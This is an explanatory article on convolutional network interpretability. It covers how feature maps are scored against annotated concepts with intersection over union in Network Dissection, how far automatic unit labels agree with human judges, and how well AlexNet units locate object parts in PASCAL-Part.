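# How convolutional feature maps are matched to human concepts, and whether recognising concepts goes with correct classification

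## What does it mean for a feature map to recognise a concept?

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes, such as "kitchen" or "school bus". It has a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous layer's output. Some of these intermediate numbers rise when a particular nameable thing, such as a wheel, a bed or the sky, appears in the image. Researchers then write that part of the network "detects" or "recognises" wheels, even if nobody trained it to find them. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) reported responses to individual objects inside a network trained only on scene labels. Each bedroom photograph was labelled "bedroom", but nobody had marked the bed. How much "recognises" means in such a report depends on what the researchers measured,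 which was usually a feature map.

### From image to feature map

A filter is a small grid of numbers, its weights, whose values come from training. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and stores the sum. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel or more and does the same again, until the filter has covered the whole image. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map. In symbols, the value at position (m, n) is

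C(m, n) = b + Σₖ Σₗ ω(k, l) · x(m + k, n + l)

where x is the image, ω the filter's weights and b a constant that also comes from training.

A 3×3 filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. Over a patch with a bright right column (1) and two dark columns (0), the weighted sum is 3. Over an evenly lit patch it is 0, and over a patch that is bright only on the left it is −3. This filter's map therefore has high values wherever the image goes from dark to bright, left to right. Most networks next apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(x, 0), which keeps the 3 and turns the −3 into 0. Some studies count every position above zero as active, while others set a higher activation threshold.

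A unit is one filter together with its output, which papers also call a "channel" or "neuron". Each layer has many units. A filter in a later layer runs over the stack of maps from the layer below instead of over the image, so its output can depend on combinations of edges and, in deeper layers, on combinations of those combinations.

Much of the research on concepts in feature maps used AlexNet, the network introduced in the 2012 paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It has five convolutional layers and was originally trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The first layer produces 96 maps of 55×55 positions. Between some layers, the network shrinks the maps by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The fifth layer produces 256 maps of only 13×13 positions, or one position for each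 block about 17 pixels wide in a 224×224 image. Such a map can show that something lamp-like is in the upper left of a room, but it is too coarse to trace the outline of the lampshade.

The receptive field of a position is the region of the image whose pixels can affect its value. It grows with depth, because each filter takes in several positions of the layer below, and each of those covers a patch of the image. For AlexNet's last pooled layer, the field is in theory a square 195 pixels a side. To measure how much of that square matters in practice, Zhou and colleagues took the images that activated a unit most, covered an 11×11 patch in one place after another (about 5,000 altered copies of each image), and recorded how much the activation changed. In their scene network, the region that affected the activation averaged about 72 pixels a side, roughly a seventh of the theoretical area.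 *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) supports this finding, showing through theory and experiment that influence within the field approaches a bell curve, so pixels near the edge have very little effect.

AlexNet pools the 256 maps from its last convolutional layer down to 6×6 each and puts the values in a list of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers. The list passes through two fully connected layers, where each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. A final layer produces one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Every class score can therefore depend on all 256 maps, and the design doesn't assign any map to a single class.

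### From looking at pictures to measuring overlap

The early evidence that maps correspond to concepts came from pictures. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) took a random subset of maps in each layer of a network much like AlexNet and found the nine strongest activations of each map. They then used deconvolution, which projects a map's activity back to the pixels that appear to have caused it, to visualise each activation. Layer 2 seemed to respond to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. The nine image patches for one layer 5 map seemed to have little in common, but the projections suggested that the map was responding to the grass behind the objects.

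Nine strong activations per map are weak evidence of what the map responds to in general. A map whose nine strongest activations are on dog faces may respond almost as strongly to thousands of images without a dog. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) lists subjective interpretation, typically by the researchers who proposed the method, as a major limitation of such work. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, wrote that earlier observations about object parts rested mostly on "casual visual inspection of few images".

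Zhou and colleagues had already used paid outside judges, who saw the 60 images that most activated a unit, named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units met the threshold of 75% fitting images. Using outside judges dealt with the researchers' own bias, but the test still covered only the images that activated each unit most. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared maps automatically with a large annotated image collection, and included weak responses and misses.

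A concept is something in an image that people can name, such as an object, part, material, texture or colour. Its concept mask is the set of pixels that annotators marked as belonging to it in a given image. In the mask for "bed", every pixel of the bed gets a 1 and every other pixel gets a 0.

Two datasets recur in this research. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes ADE20K, a set of about 25,000 scene photographs. A single expert annotator outlined and named the objects in them, along with many of their parts, so that every pixel has a label. *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) describes Places365, a set of web images with 1.8 million training photographs in 365 scene categories. Each photograph has one scene label and no outlines. A researcher can train a network on Places365 and then use ADE20K as a probe dataset,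 which is a set of annotated images used to find out what the network's units respond to.

The masks are made by people and contain errors. When the ADE20K annotator redid 61 images after six months, an average of 82.4% of the pixels received the same label as before. The disagreements were split about evenly among differences in outlines, differences in names, and objects labelled in only one version. In one image, the same ground was labelled "snow" in one version and "ground" in the other. It is therefore unreasonable to expect a feature map to match the masks perfectly, since the annotator did not do so either.

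### Intersection over union, and correlation

A recognition score is any number for how well a feature map, or a group of maps, picks out a concept. The standard one is intersection over union (IoU). The researcher enlarges the map to the size of the image, applies an activation threshold to get an active region A, and compares that region with the concept mask M:

IoU = |A ∩ M| / |A ∪ M|

The numerator is the number of pixels in both regions, and the denominator is the number in at least one. Suppose the mask has 100 pixels, the active region has 80, and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. An IoU of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap.

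The IoU falls when the active region is too large or too small. For a mask of 100 pixels, an active region of 400 pixels that covers the whole mask has an IoU of 100/400 = 0.25, and a region of 10 pixels inside the mask has an IoU of 10/100 = 0.1. Coarse maps also limit the IoU for small concepts. One active position on a 13×13 map, enlarged as a plain square, covers about 17 × 17 = 289 pixels, so its IoU with a door handle of 100 pixels could not exceed 0.35 even if it were in exactly the right place. A low IoU can therefore come from the map's resolution as well as from a poor match.

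IoU can also be computed over whole images instead of pixels, which makes it easier to see why people prefer it to simpler counts. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a unit that is active for the dogs and the cat. Scoring each label by the share of active pictures it fits, which is roughly what the workers looking at 60 top images did, gives full marks to both "pet" and "animal". IoU gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so the right label, "pet", scores highest.

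To test whether recognition goes with accuracy, one compares two lists of numbers, such as the average recognition score and the share of correct answers for each kind of scene. Pearson correlation measures how closely such pairs follow a straight line, from 1 (they rise together exactly) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one falls exactly as the other rises). To compute it, one subtracts each list's average from its values, multiplies the paired results, and divides the mean of these products by the product of the two standard deviations. In *Relating Input Concepts to Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Xie, Sarker and colleagues (2017) call a correlation of 0.187 weak and one of 0.444 moderate.

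### Three claims that share one word

"This map recognises beds" can mean that the map's active region overlaps beds, that the map responds only to beds, or that the network uses the map to decide that a photograph shows a bedroom. Writers easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

IoU measures overlap, so feature maps can get a respectable score even if they also respond to other things. How much the score reflects those other responses depends on which images are used to compute it. Xie and colleagues define a concept as recognised when a set of positions across the late feature maps activates only because the concept is present. However, their score measures overlap on images in which annotators had marked the concept, so it cannot show how the same maps respond to images without it.

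A unit can overlap well with a concept and still respond to many other things. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, took the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks and tested them on ImageNet photographs. None of the three met the 75% standard for a detector on its 60 strongest images. The test is a little harsh, because each ImageNet photograph has only one class label, so a street scene with a bus in it may count against the unit. Their Monarch butterfly example is harder to dismiss. It concerns a neuron in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers, which has no feature map, but the same reasoning applies. Of the 60 images that activated this neuron most, 59 were Monarchs. The other 1,182 Monarch images fell below that level, and 72 of them produced no activation. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs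 from the rest, over 99% of the images above it were something else. This is partly because Monarchs were rare, with 1,241 among some 720,000 images, so other images will far outnumber them if the neuron responds to even a modest share of those images.

Newer networks and labelling methods have not removed the problem. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), a neuron labelled "snowy mountain" was active on 95% of snowy-mountain images, but also on 52.57% of the others. One reason to expect this is that ADE20K has 3,169 class labels and AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 maps, so there are too few maps for each concept to have its own. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) makes the general point that when independent concepts outnumber neurons, one concept is often spread over several neurons and one neuron often represents several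 concepts.

Whether a map recognises a concept is a separate question from whether the network uses that map to classify. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph of a car and recorded, at each position, the activity of the strongest layer 5 map and the probability the network gave to the correct class. The map's activity depended on some text on the car, while the probability depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest map responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on a dog. These single images cannot show how common such mismatches are, but they do show that a network's most active map is not a reliable guide to what its classification depends on.

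Oikarinen and colleagues separate explanations of what activates a unit from explanations of how the unit affects the output. Most published labels are of the first kind. Finding out how a unit affects the output requires intervening on the network, for example by ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero and measuring what the network then gets wrong. Many labels are based on a unit's strongest activations, which may also be a poor guide to its effect on the output. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that a neuron's highest range of activation accounts for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs that activate it weakly are often very different from those that activate it most strongly.

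## How is one feature map matched to a named concept?

Network Dissection names a unit by comparing its feature maps with annotated images and picking the concept whose masks they overlap best. Bau and colleagues published the method in 2017 and tested it on networks ranging from AlexNet to the much deeper ResNet-152. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls it pioneering and lists successors that replace the single-word label with a logical formula, an automatic description or a combination of concepts.

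The procedure involves no further training. The researcher runs the annotated images through the trained network, records every unit's maps, and does the remaining calculations on those maps.

### The probe dataset

Bau and colleagues assembled a probe dataset called Broden ("Broadly and Densely Labeled") from ADE20K and four other collections, which added more objects and parts along with materials and textures. Broden has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts in six categories.

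| Category | Example | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | street | 468 | 38 |
| Object | flower | 584 | 491 |
| Part | headboard | 234 | 854 |
| Material | metal | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | swirly | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | pink | 11 | 59,250 |

The category counts add up to 1,376, and the paper does not explain why this is more than 1,197. Some words may count in two categories.

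To combine the collections, the researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least 10 images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, so the mask for "street" covers every pixel of a street photograph. Software assigned the colour labels, giving each pixel one of eleven common colour names.

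### From activations to a label

The researcher first sets an activation threshold for each unit. This means pooling the values at every position of the unit's map, over all the images, and finding the level Tₖ that only 0.5% of them exceed:

P(aₖ > Tₖ) = 0.005

Here aₖ is the activation of unit k. Each unit has its own threshold, so a unit with generally large values does not get a larger active region than one with small values. A map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions, so the 0.5% limit allows an average of only 0.845 active positions per image. A unit can have many active positions in a few images and none in the rest.

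Next, the researcher enlarges each map to the size of the concept masks. Each map value goes at the centre of its receptive field, and bilinear interpolation then gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest map values. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out that a unit may respond to something off-centre in its field, which would put the enlarged map a few pixels out of place (*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method). The pixels whose enlarged value is at least Tₖ form the active region Mₖ(x) for image x.

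The recognition score is an IoU in which both the numerator and the denominator are sums over many images:

IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

where L꜀(x) is the mask of concept c. Suppose that in one image of a lamp the overlap is 60 pixels and the union 120, for an IoU of 0.5. In a second image there is no lamp, but the unit is active on 80 pixels of a vase. The sums are now 60 and 120 + 80 = 200, and the score falls to 0.3. The score therefore takes account of responses to images without the concept. It also gives more weight to large objects, since one lamp that fills the frame has more pixels than many lamps in the distance.

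The sums for a concept leave out images with no annotations in its category. Many texture images, for example, have no object labels, so there is no record of whether they contain a lamp. Activity on these images does not count against a unit being matched to "lamp".

After repeating the calculation for every concept, the researcher gives the unit the label with the highest score. Bau and colleagues call the unit a "detector" if that score is above 0.04. They summarise a layer by its number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts its detectors are labelled with. This can be much smaller than the number of detectors. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, found 81 object detectors among the 256 units of the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, but these covered only 40 different objects. In the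 last layer of a ResNet trained on scenes, 774 units were object detectors, covering 84 different objects.

### How to read a score of 0.04

An IoU of 0.04 can be well above chance, depending on how much of the dataset the concept covers. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a concept covers 2% of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5%. If the unit's activity is unrelated to the concept, the expected overlap is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001 of all pixels. The union is 0.02 + 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0249, so the IoU is about 0.004. If all the activity falls inside the concept, the IoU reaches its maximum of 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. A score of 0.04 is therefore about ten times what chance would give and about a sixth of the maximum.

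The same calculation gives very different ranges for other concept sizes. The last column shows the share of the unit's active region that must lie inside the concept for the score to reach 0.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | IoU if activity is random | Highest possible IoU | Share of active region needed for 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.003 | 1.00 | 8% |
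| 2% | 0.004 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 10% | 0.005 | 0.05 | 81% |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.025 | impossible |

So for a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, a unit can count as a detector even if four fifths of its active region lies outside the concept. For a concept that covers 20%, a unit fails even if it is active only within the concept. These limits are approximate, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the images that count towards a score. But they show that the 0.04 threshold is not equally strict for every concept, and that an IoU of 0.04 does not mean "4% accurate".

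Loose matches appear to be common in practice. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied Network Dissection to the last layer of a smaller ResNet, with ADE20K as the probe dataset. The best labels had an average IoU of 0.05. On average, only 14% of a unit's active region lay inside the concept assigned to it, and the active region covered only 15% of the concept's pixels.

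The best units score much higher than this. In Bau and colleagues' comparison of networks trained on Places365, the top train unit scored 0.293 in ResNet-152, 0.145 in GoogLeNet and 0.126 in VGG-16. The top house units scored 0.142, 0.137 and 0.070 in the same networks. Bau and colleagues report that moving the 0.04 cut-off changes the number of detectors in each network but not the order of the networks. This supports using the cut-off to compare networks, but it doesn't make a label with a score of 0.05 more reliable.

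Scores from different versions of the method are not directly comparable. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) let each unit be active on 1% of pixels instead of 0.5%, but kept the cut-off score at 0.04. They also replaced hand-drawn outlines with masks from a segmentation model, a program that labels the pixels of an image, which let them score each unit against 1,825 concepts. If a unit is active on 1% of pixels and a concept covers 2%, their score can reach 0.5, and the unit needs only about 12% of its active region inside the concept to pass.

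One of their examples shows that a unit with a low IoU can still be informative. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 had an IoU of 0.09 for "airplane", but its highest activation in each image separated ImageNet's two airplane classes from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on other images, so guessing gives 50%.) The network's training labels included airfields and runways but no airplanes.

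The unit is still not a reliable airplane detector, for the same reason as the Monarch butterfly neuron. Only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes. If the threshold correctly classifies 85.6% of airplane images and 85.6% of other images, then among 1,000 images drawn evenly from the classes, about 1.7 airplanes and 144 other images would exceed it.

### Which concepts appear at which layer

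Bau and colleagues ran the method on all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on the scene collection Places205 and one on ImageNet. Colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Sample units in the scene network had labels such as "red" and "orange" in the first layer, "grass" and "banded" in the third, and "bed", "car" and "mountain" in the fifth.

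This agrees with earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, in which paid workers named the theme of each unit's top 60 images. Early layers had more units for simple elements and colours, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. The workers could write any word they liked, so the trend does not come from Broden's list of concepts.

The training task also affected the number and kind of object detectors. Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted 49 detectors for 21 objects in the ImageNet AlexNet, and 81 detectors for 40 objects in the scene network. The scene network may have more because a scene contains many objects, and recognising several of them helps to identify it. The most common object was "dog" in the ImageNet network and "water" in the scene network.

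Bau, Zhu and colleagues found that the last of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers matched 51 object classes, the most of any layer, along with 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts was highest two layers earlier, at 25, but that layer already matched 28 object classes. The layers do not simply progress from parts to objects, because within each layer some units match objects while others match parts, materials or colours.

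### Do people agree with the labels?

Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels on the AlexNet trained on Places205, comparing them with phrases that workers had written for the same units in the 2014 study. For each unit, they used the most common phrase or, if the workers disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. They counted a unit as interpretable only if raters judged this phrase valid. Raters then saw 15 images with the unit's most active regions highlighted, together with a word or phrase, and voted on whether it described most of the regions. The human-written and automatic labels appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which was which.

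| Layer | Interpretable units | Human-written labels accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

At the last layer, the automatic labels are good but clearly worse than the human ones. The gap is 20 percentage points, which is large for labels that Bau and colleagues call "comparable". The test favoured the human labels, though, because it included only units whose human-written phrases raters had already approved.

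The 71% also applies only to the 194 interpretable units. It corresponds to about 138 units, or 54% of the 256 in the layer. For the 62 uninterpretable units, people had not produced a phrase that raters accepted, so there was no human description to compare with the automatic label.

Agreement varied with the kind of concept. In the last layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units and 86% for scene units, slightly more than the 81% for human-written scene labels. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of the automatic labels, compared with 96% of the human-written ones. But there were only 23 texture units and 21 scene units, so the percentages for those two kinds depend on a few cases.

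Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result at the first layer to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe most of the units there. Their examples fit this explanation, such as a first-layer unit that people called "green" and the method labelled "veined". Some disagreements in later layers are harder to explain by a lack of concepts in Broden. For example, people called one fourth-layer unit "windows" and the method called it "chequered". A grid of windows is also a chequered pattern, and 15 pictures of windows may not be enough to tell which of the two the unit responds to.

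The check is limited because raters, as in the 2014 study, saw only the regions where a unit was most active. A label could pass even if the unit missed most examples of the concept.

### What the labels leave out

A unit can only get a label that is in the dataset. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. They also describe a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools. Its overlap with "chair" would be small, so it might not count as a detector of any concept, although a person could easily describe it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) describes the method's need for a comprehensive set of concepts and labelled images as a strong assumption. A unit may score low because it has no consistent theme or because nobody annotated its theme.

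Most of Broden's concepts have no matching unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) reports that about a quarter have a match, even for ResNet. Newer segmentation models can add concepts without more hand annotation, and *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) compares labels from such models with labels from human masks.

A unit's label can also leave out other things the unit responds to. One GoogLeNet unit was among the two best "dog" units in its network, with an IoU of 0.152, but its strongest activations also included horses. Another unit in the network, with an IoU of 0.144 for "airplane", was active on white ellipsoids as well as jets. When a unit scores above 0.04 for several concepts, the method keeps only the highest, so a list of labels doesn't show whether "horse" was a close second to "dog". The method also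 scores each unit alone, so it doesn't find concepts that several units represent together.

Another problem is that the 0.5% threshold discards nearly all of a unit's activity. Zhou, Bau and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer objects with the tightest threshold, while more units received general labels such as colours and textures with the loosest. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at looser thresholds the best label for both was "brown". The researchers chose 0.5% because it brings out the specific concept.

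Part of this effect follows from the formula. A colour that covers 20% of the dataset can score at most 0.025 when 0.5% of pixels are active, but up to 0.2 when 4% are active. Even random activity on 4% of pixels would score about 0.034 for that colour, compared with 0.014 for an object that covers 2% of the dataset. So a "brown" label at a loose threshold may be weak evidence of what the unit detects, and the tight threshold makes it hard for any common colour to get the highest score.

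La Rosa and colleagues examined the activity that Network Dissection discards. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found the best label for each range, allowing combinations of up to three concepts. Labels such as "black or blue or grey" were assigned to 93% of units in the weakest range, 37% in the second, and 1% or less in the top three. Units in untrained networks received the same kind of label, which suggests that the procedure returns these labels when activity has no particular meaning. Much of the activity that Network Dissection ignores therefore carries information about concepts.

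Labelling a unit across its full activation range often changes how it is interpreted. One unit responded to streets in every range, but the settings became more specific as activation rose. Another had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Earlier researchers had judged that 31% of units respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units over the full range and put the share at about 85%. They warn that these judgements are subjective. Their criterion was also strict, since one unrelated label in any of the five ranges was enough to include a unit in that 85%.

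*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) found something similar with labels from a model that compares images with text. The labels of the most interpretable units fitted the 0.1% of images that activated them most, but images drawn from the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label. Colour labels fitted these wider samples better than object labels did. The paper attributes the poorer fit partly to the probe dataset, which has few images of any one object. If a unit responds most to lamps, for example, its ranking has to continue with other things once the images of lamps run out.

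## Do object parts have feature maps of their own?

Network Dissection has difficulty with object parts such as muzzles, wings and wheels, because the coarse maps of the last convolutional layer keep the IoU low for anything small. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tried to remove this handicap in a 2016 study (revised in 2017) that measured how well AlexNet's units could locate 105 kinds of object part. They gave the units a lot of help, but only about a third of the parts had a reasonably reliable detector, and most of those parts were large.

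The parts come from PASCAL-Part, a dataset that Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Detect What You Can*. They added a mask for each part to the photographs in an older dataset, PASCAL VOC 2010, and suggest merging small parts when a task needs coarser ones. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did this, for instance merging upper and lower arms into "arm", and dropped parts that averaged 15 pixels or less in width and height. Each remaining part belongs to one of 16 object classes, so "cat head" and "cow head" count separately. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) still used part annotations of this kind, taking animal images from a version with 194 kinds of part to test models that combine vision and language.

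The network was an AlexNet that other researchers had adapted to detect the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC. Its input was a crop around a single object, with a little background at the edges, stretched to a standard size.

### From activation peaks to boxes

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted every peak on a feature map as a detection, with no activation threshold. A peak is any position with a higher value than its neighbours. They used the peak's receptive field as the detection's box and its activation as the confidence.

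These boxes fit parts badly. In layer 5 the receptive field covers most of the object and is always square, while a leg is long and thin. A unit may also respond to something near the edge of its field. The researchers therefore trained a regressor for each pairing of a unit with a part. The regressor is a formula that moves and resizes the box to fit the part. Its 11 inputs are the two coordinates of the peak and the nine activations in the 3×3 block around it. It predicts the centre, width and height of the part's box from weighted sums of these inputs. If a unit always peaks on a cow's forehead, for example, the regressor can learn how far the head extends below that point.

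A box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated box for the part is at least 0.4. This threshold can't be compared directly with Network Dissection's 0.04, because it applies to the overlap between one fitted box and one part, whereas Network Dissection calculates IoU from pixels added up over the whole dataset.

A good detector finds most examples of a part and raises few false alarms. Average precision (AP) measures both. To compute it, the researcher sorts a unit's boxes from strongest to weakest activation and works down the list. Recall is the share of all annotated examples found so far, and precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

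Suppose the images contain four wheels and a unit produces five ranked boxes, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 1 when the unit finds the first wheel, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The unit misses the fourth wheel, which counts as 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69, or 69 out of 100. False alarms lower the AP only if they rank above correct boxes, so a unit can have many weak, meaningless peaks and still score well.

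### Combining units

A part can look very different from one image to the next, and one unit may respond only to some of its appearances, so the researchers also pooled the boxes of several units. Layer 5 has 256 units and 2²⁵⁶ possible selections, too many to try, so they searched with a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random selections of about five units each. In each of 100 rounds, it scores every selection by the AP of its pooled boxes, favours the better ones, mixes pairs of them and makes random changes. Researchers have since combined maps in other ways, including greedy selection and weights learned by a method called Net2Vec.

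The search did better than taking the top-scoring units. In the first version of the study, the selections it found averaged an AP of 27.3, against 22.1 for the same number of top-scoring units. The single best unit averaged 22.7, so adding more top-scoring units slightly lowered the score. The best units often respond to the same view of a part, so a second one can add false alarms without finding many new examples. The first version used a longer list of 123 parts, so its averages are not comparable with the revised ones.

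In the revised study, the best single units in layer 5 averaged an AP of 6.1 with their plain receptive fields and 19.0 with the regressor. Combinations raised the average to 24.2, a much smaller gain than the regressor gave.

The averages hide very large differences between parts:

| Part | Best unit, layer 1 | Best unit, layer 5 | Best combination, layer 5 | Units in that combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
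| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 | 25 |
| Cow torso | 43.1 | 65.2 | 78.8 | 42 |
| Person head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 16 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| Car wheel | 3.5 | 35.4 | 39.4 | 17 |
| Cow head | 12.9 | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| Bird wing | 4.6 | 7.7 | 16.0 | 36 |
| Cat tail | 1.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 | 24 |

A person's head comes closest to having a feature map of its own, because the search found no combination of units that beat the best single unit. A cow's head has no such unit, and it took a combination of 34 units to reach 41.7.

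### How to read the 34 parts

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues count a part as present in the network if the best combination in layer 5 has an AP above 30, a threshold they call generous. Thirty-four of the 105 parts pass: nine sides of buses, cars and trains, seven torsos, six heads, three kinds of wheel, five parts that make up much of an object (such as a TV's screen), and four others, including dogs' muzzles and people's hair.

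Ten of the 34 parts are poor evidence that the network has learned parts, because a single unit in layer 1, where units respond to simple features such as edges and colours, already scores above 30 on them. The ten are bottle bodies, potted plants without the pot, TV screens, the front sections of trains, and the torsos of six kinds of animal. This is probably because these parts fill so much of the crop that the regressor can draw roughly the right box around almost any peak.

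Only 23 of the 34 parts pass with a single layer 5 unit; the other 11 need a combination of units. Ten of those 23 also pass in layer 1, which leaves 13 that seem to have a map of their own. These are the heads of cats, dogs and people, the wheels of bicycles, cars and motorbikes, people's hair and torsos, and five sides of buses and cars. This count is strict, since layer 5 scored higher than layer 1 on all ten excluded parts, but 13 is a better answer than 34 to the question of how many parts have their own feature maps.

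The test was also lenient in other ways. The researchers tested units for "cat head" only on crops of cats, so a unit could respond just as strongly to dogs' heads or round cushions without lowering its score. The scores come from PASCAL-Part's training images, and the researchers fitted the regressors to a training set as well, so scores on new images might be lower. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a detector that would work on ordinary photographs.

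A failure to find a part is more informative, because it came despite all this help, but it still doesn't prove that the network has no information about the part. Pooling the boxes can find a part that different units detect in different images, but it would miss a part that the network represents only through two units being active together.

The results look better if false alarms are ignored. For 71 of the 105 parts, the best combination found more than half of the annotated examples. The combination for car doors found about 80% of the annotated doors but had an AP of only 24.0. Many parts therefore activate some group of units, but the same units are also active on other things.

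A part's size relative to the object correlates with AP at 0.7, so size alone would account for about half of the variation in AP between parts (0.7² = 0.49). Some of this correlation may come from the method, since it is easier to reach an IoU of 0.4 with a large box than with a small one.

Later work avoided boxes. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) uses "location instability", which measures how much the distance between a unit's peak and annotated landmarks varies from image to image. If a unit always peaks at the same point on a bird's neck, the distance from that peak to the beak should vary little. The measure works for unnamed parts, such as half of a head, and does not depend on the size of the receptive field. The paper also trains networks so that most units each respond to one part. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), such units matched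 annotated parts better than ordinary units did in every comparison. Parts can evidently have maps of their own if the training encourages it, but these results do not show how common such maps are in an ordinary network.

Whether a network is trained to classify or to detect objects seems to matter little. In the first version of the AlexNet study, combinations from a network trained only to classify whole ImageNet photographs averaged 26.2, compared with 27.2 for the network trained to detect objects. A deeper network, VGG-16, reached 28.8. The revised study added a network trained to classify scenes, in which fewer parts emerged. This makes sense, because classifying scenes depends less on how the parts of an object, such as a cow, fit together.

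### What people saw in the maps

Like Broden, PASCAL-Part lacks labels for some things, such as a car's door handle, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also had two expert annotators examine the units. For each of the 256 units in layer 5 and each of the 16 object classes, an annotator saw the ten images of that class that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted. The annotator then decided whether the regions consistently covered the same thing and, if so, named it. Both annotators examined one of the classes and gave the same kind of answer 79% of the time.

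On average, 7% of the units, or about 18, responded to a part of the object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and about 10% to other consistent patterns, including colours, textures, pieces of parts and groups of parts. Most units showed no consistent pattern.

The 7% is an average per object class, so more than 7% of the units may respond to some part. A unit that responds to wheels will find none in pictures of cats, so it may well look inconsistent there. This probably explains much of the difference from the 60% that Zhou and colleagues reported, since their workers saw the top images from the whole collection instead of from one class at a time.

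Some units responded to the same part in several kinds of object, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. One unit responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats, so people would label it differently depending on which class they looked at. Wheels, legs and paws all touch the ground, but nobody tested whether this is what the unit responds to.

The annotators found units for 59 of the parts labelled in PASCAL-Part, while the AP test found units for 34. The annotators also found units for 29 parts that PASCAL-Part does not label, including animals' bellies and the noses of aeroplanes. The human test is easier to pass because it uses only ten strong activations per class. Twenty-four parts passed both tests. Most of the ten parts that passed only the AP test were animal torsos and sides of vehicles, and for the torsos the annotators preferred narrower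 names such as "back".

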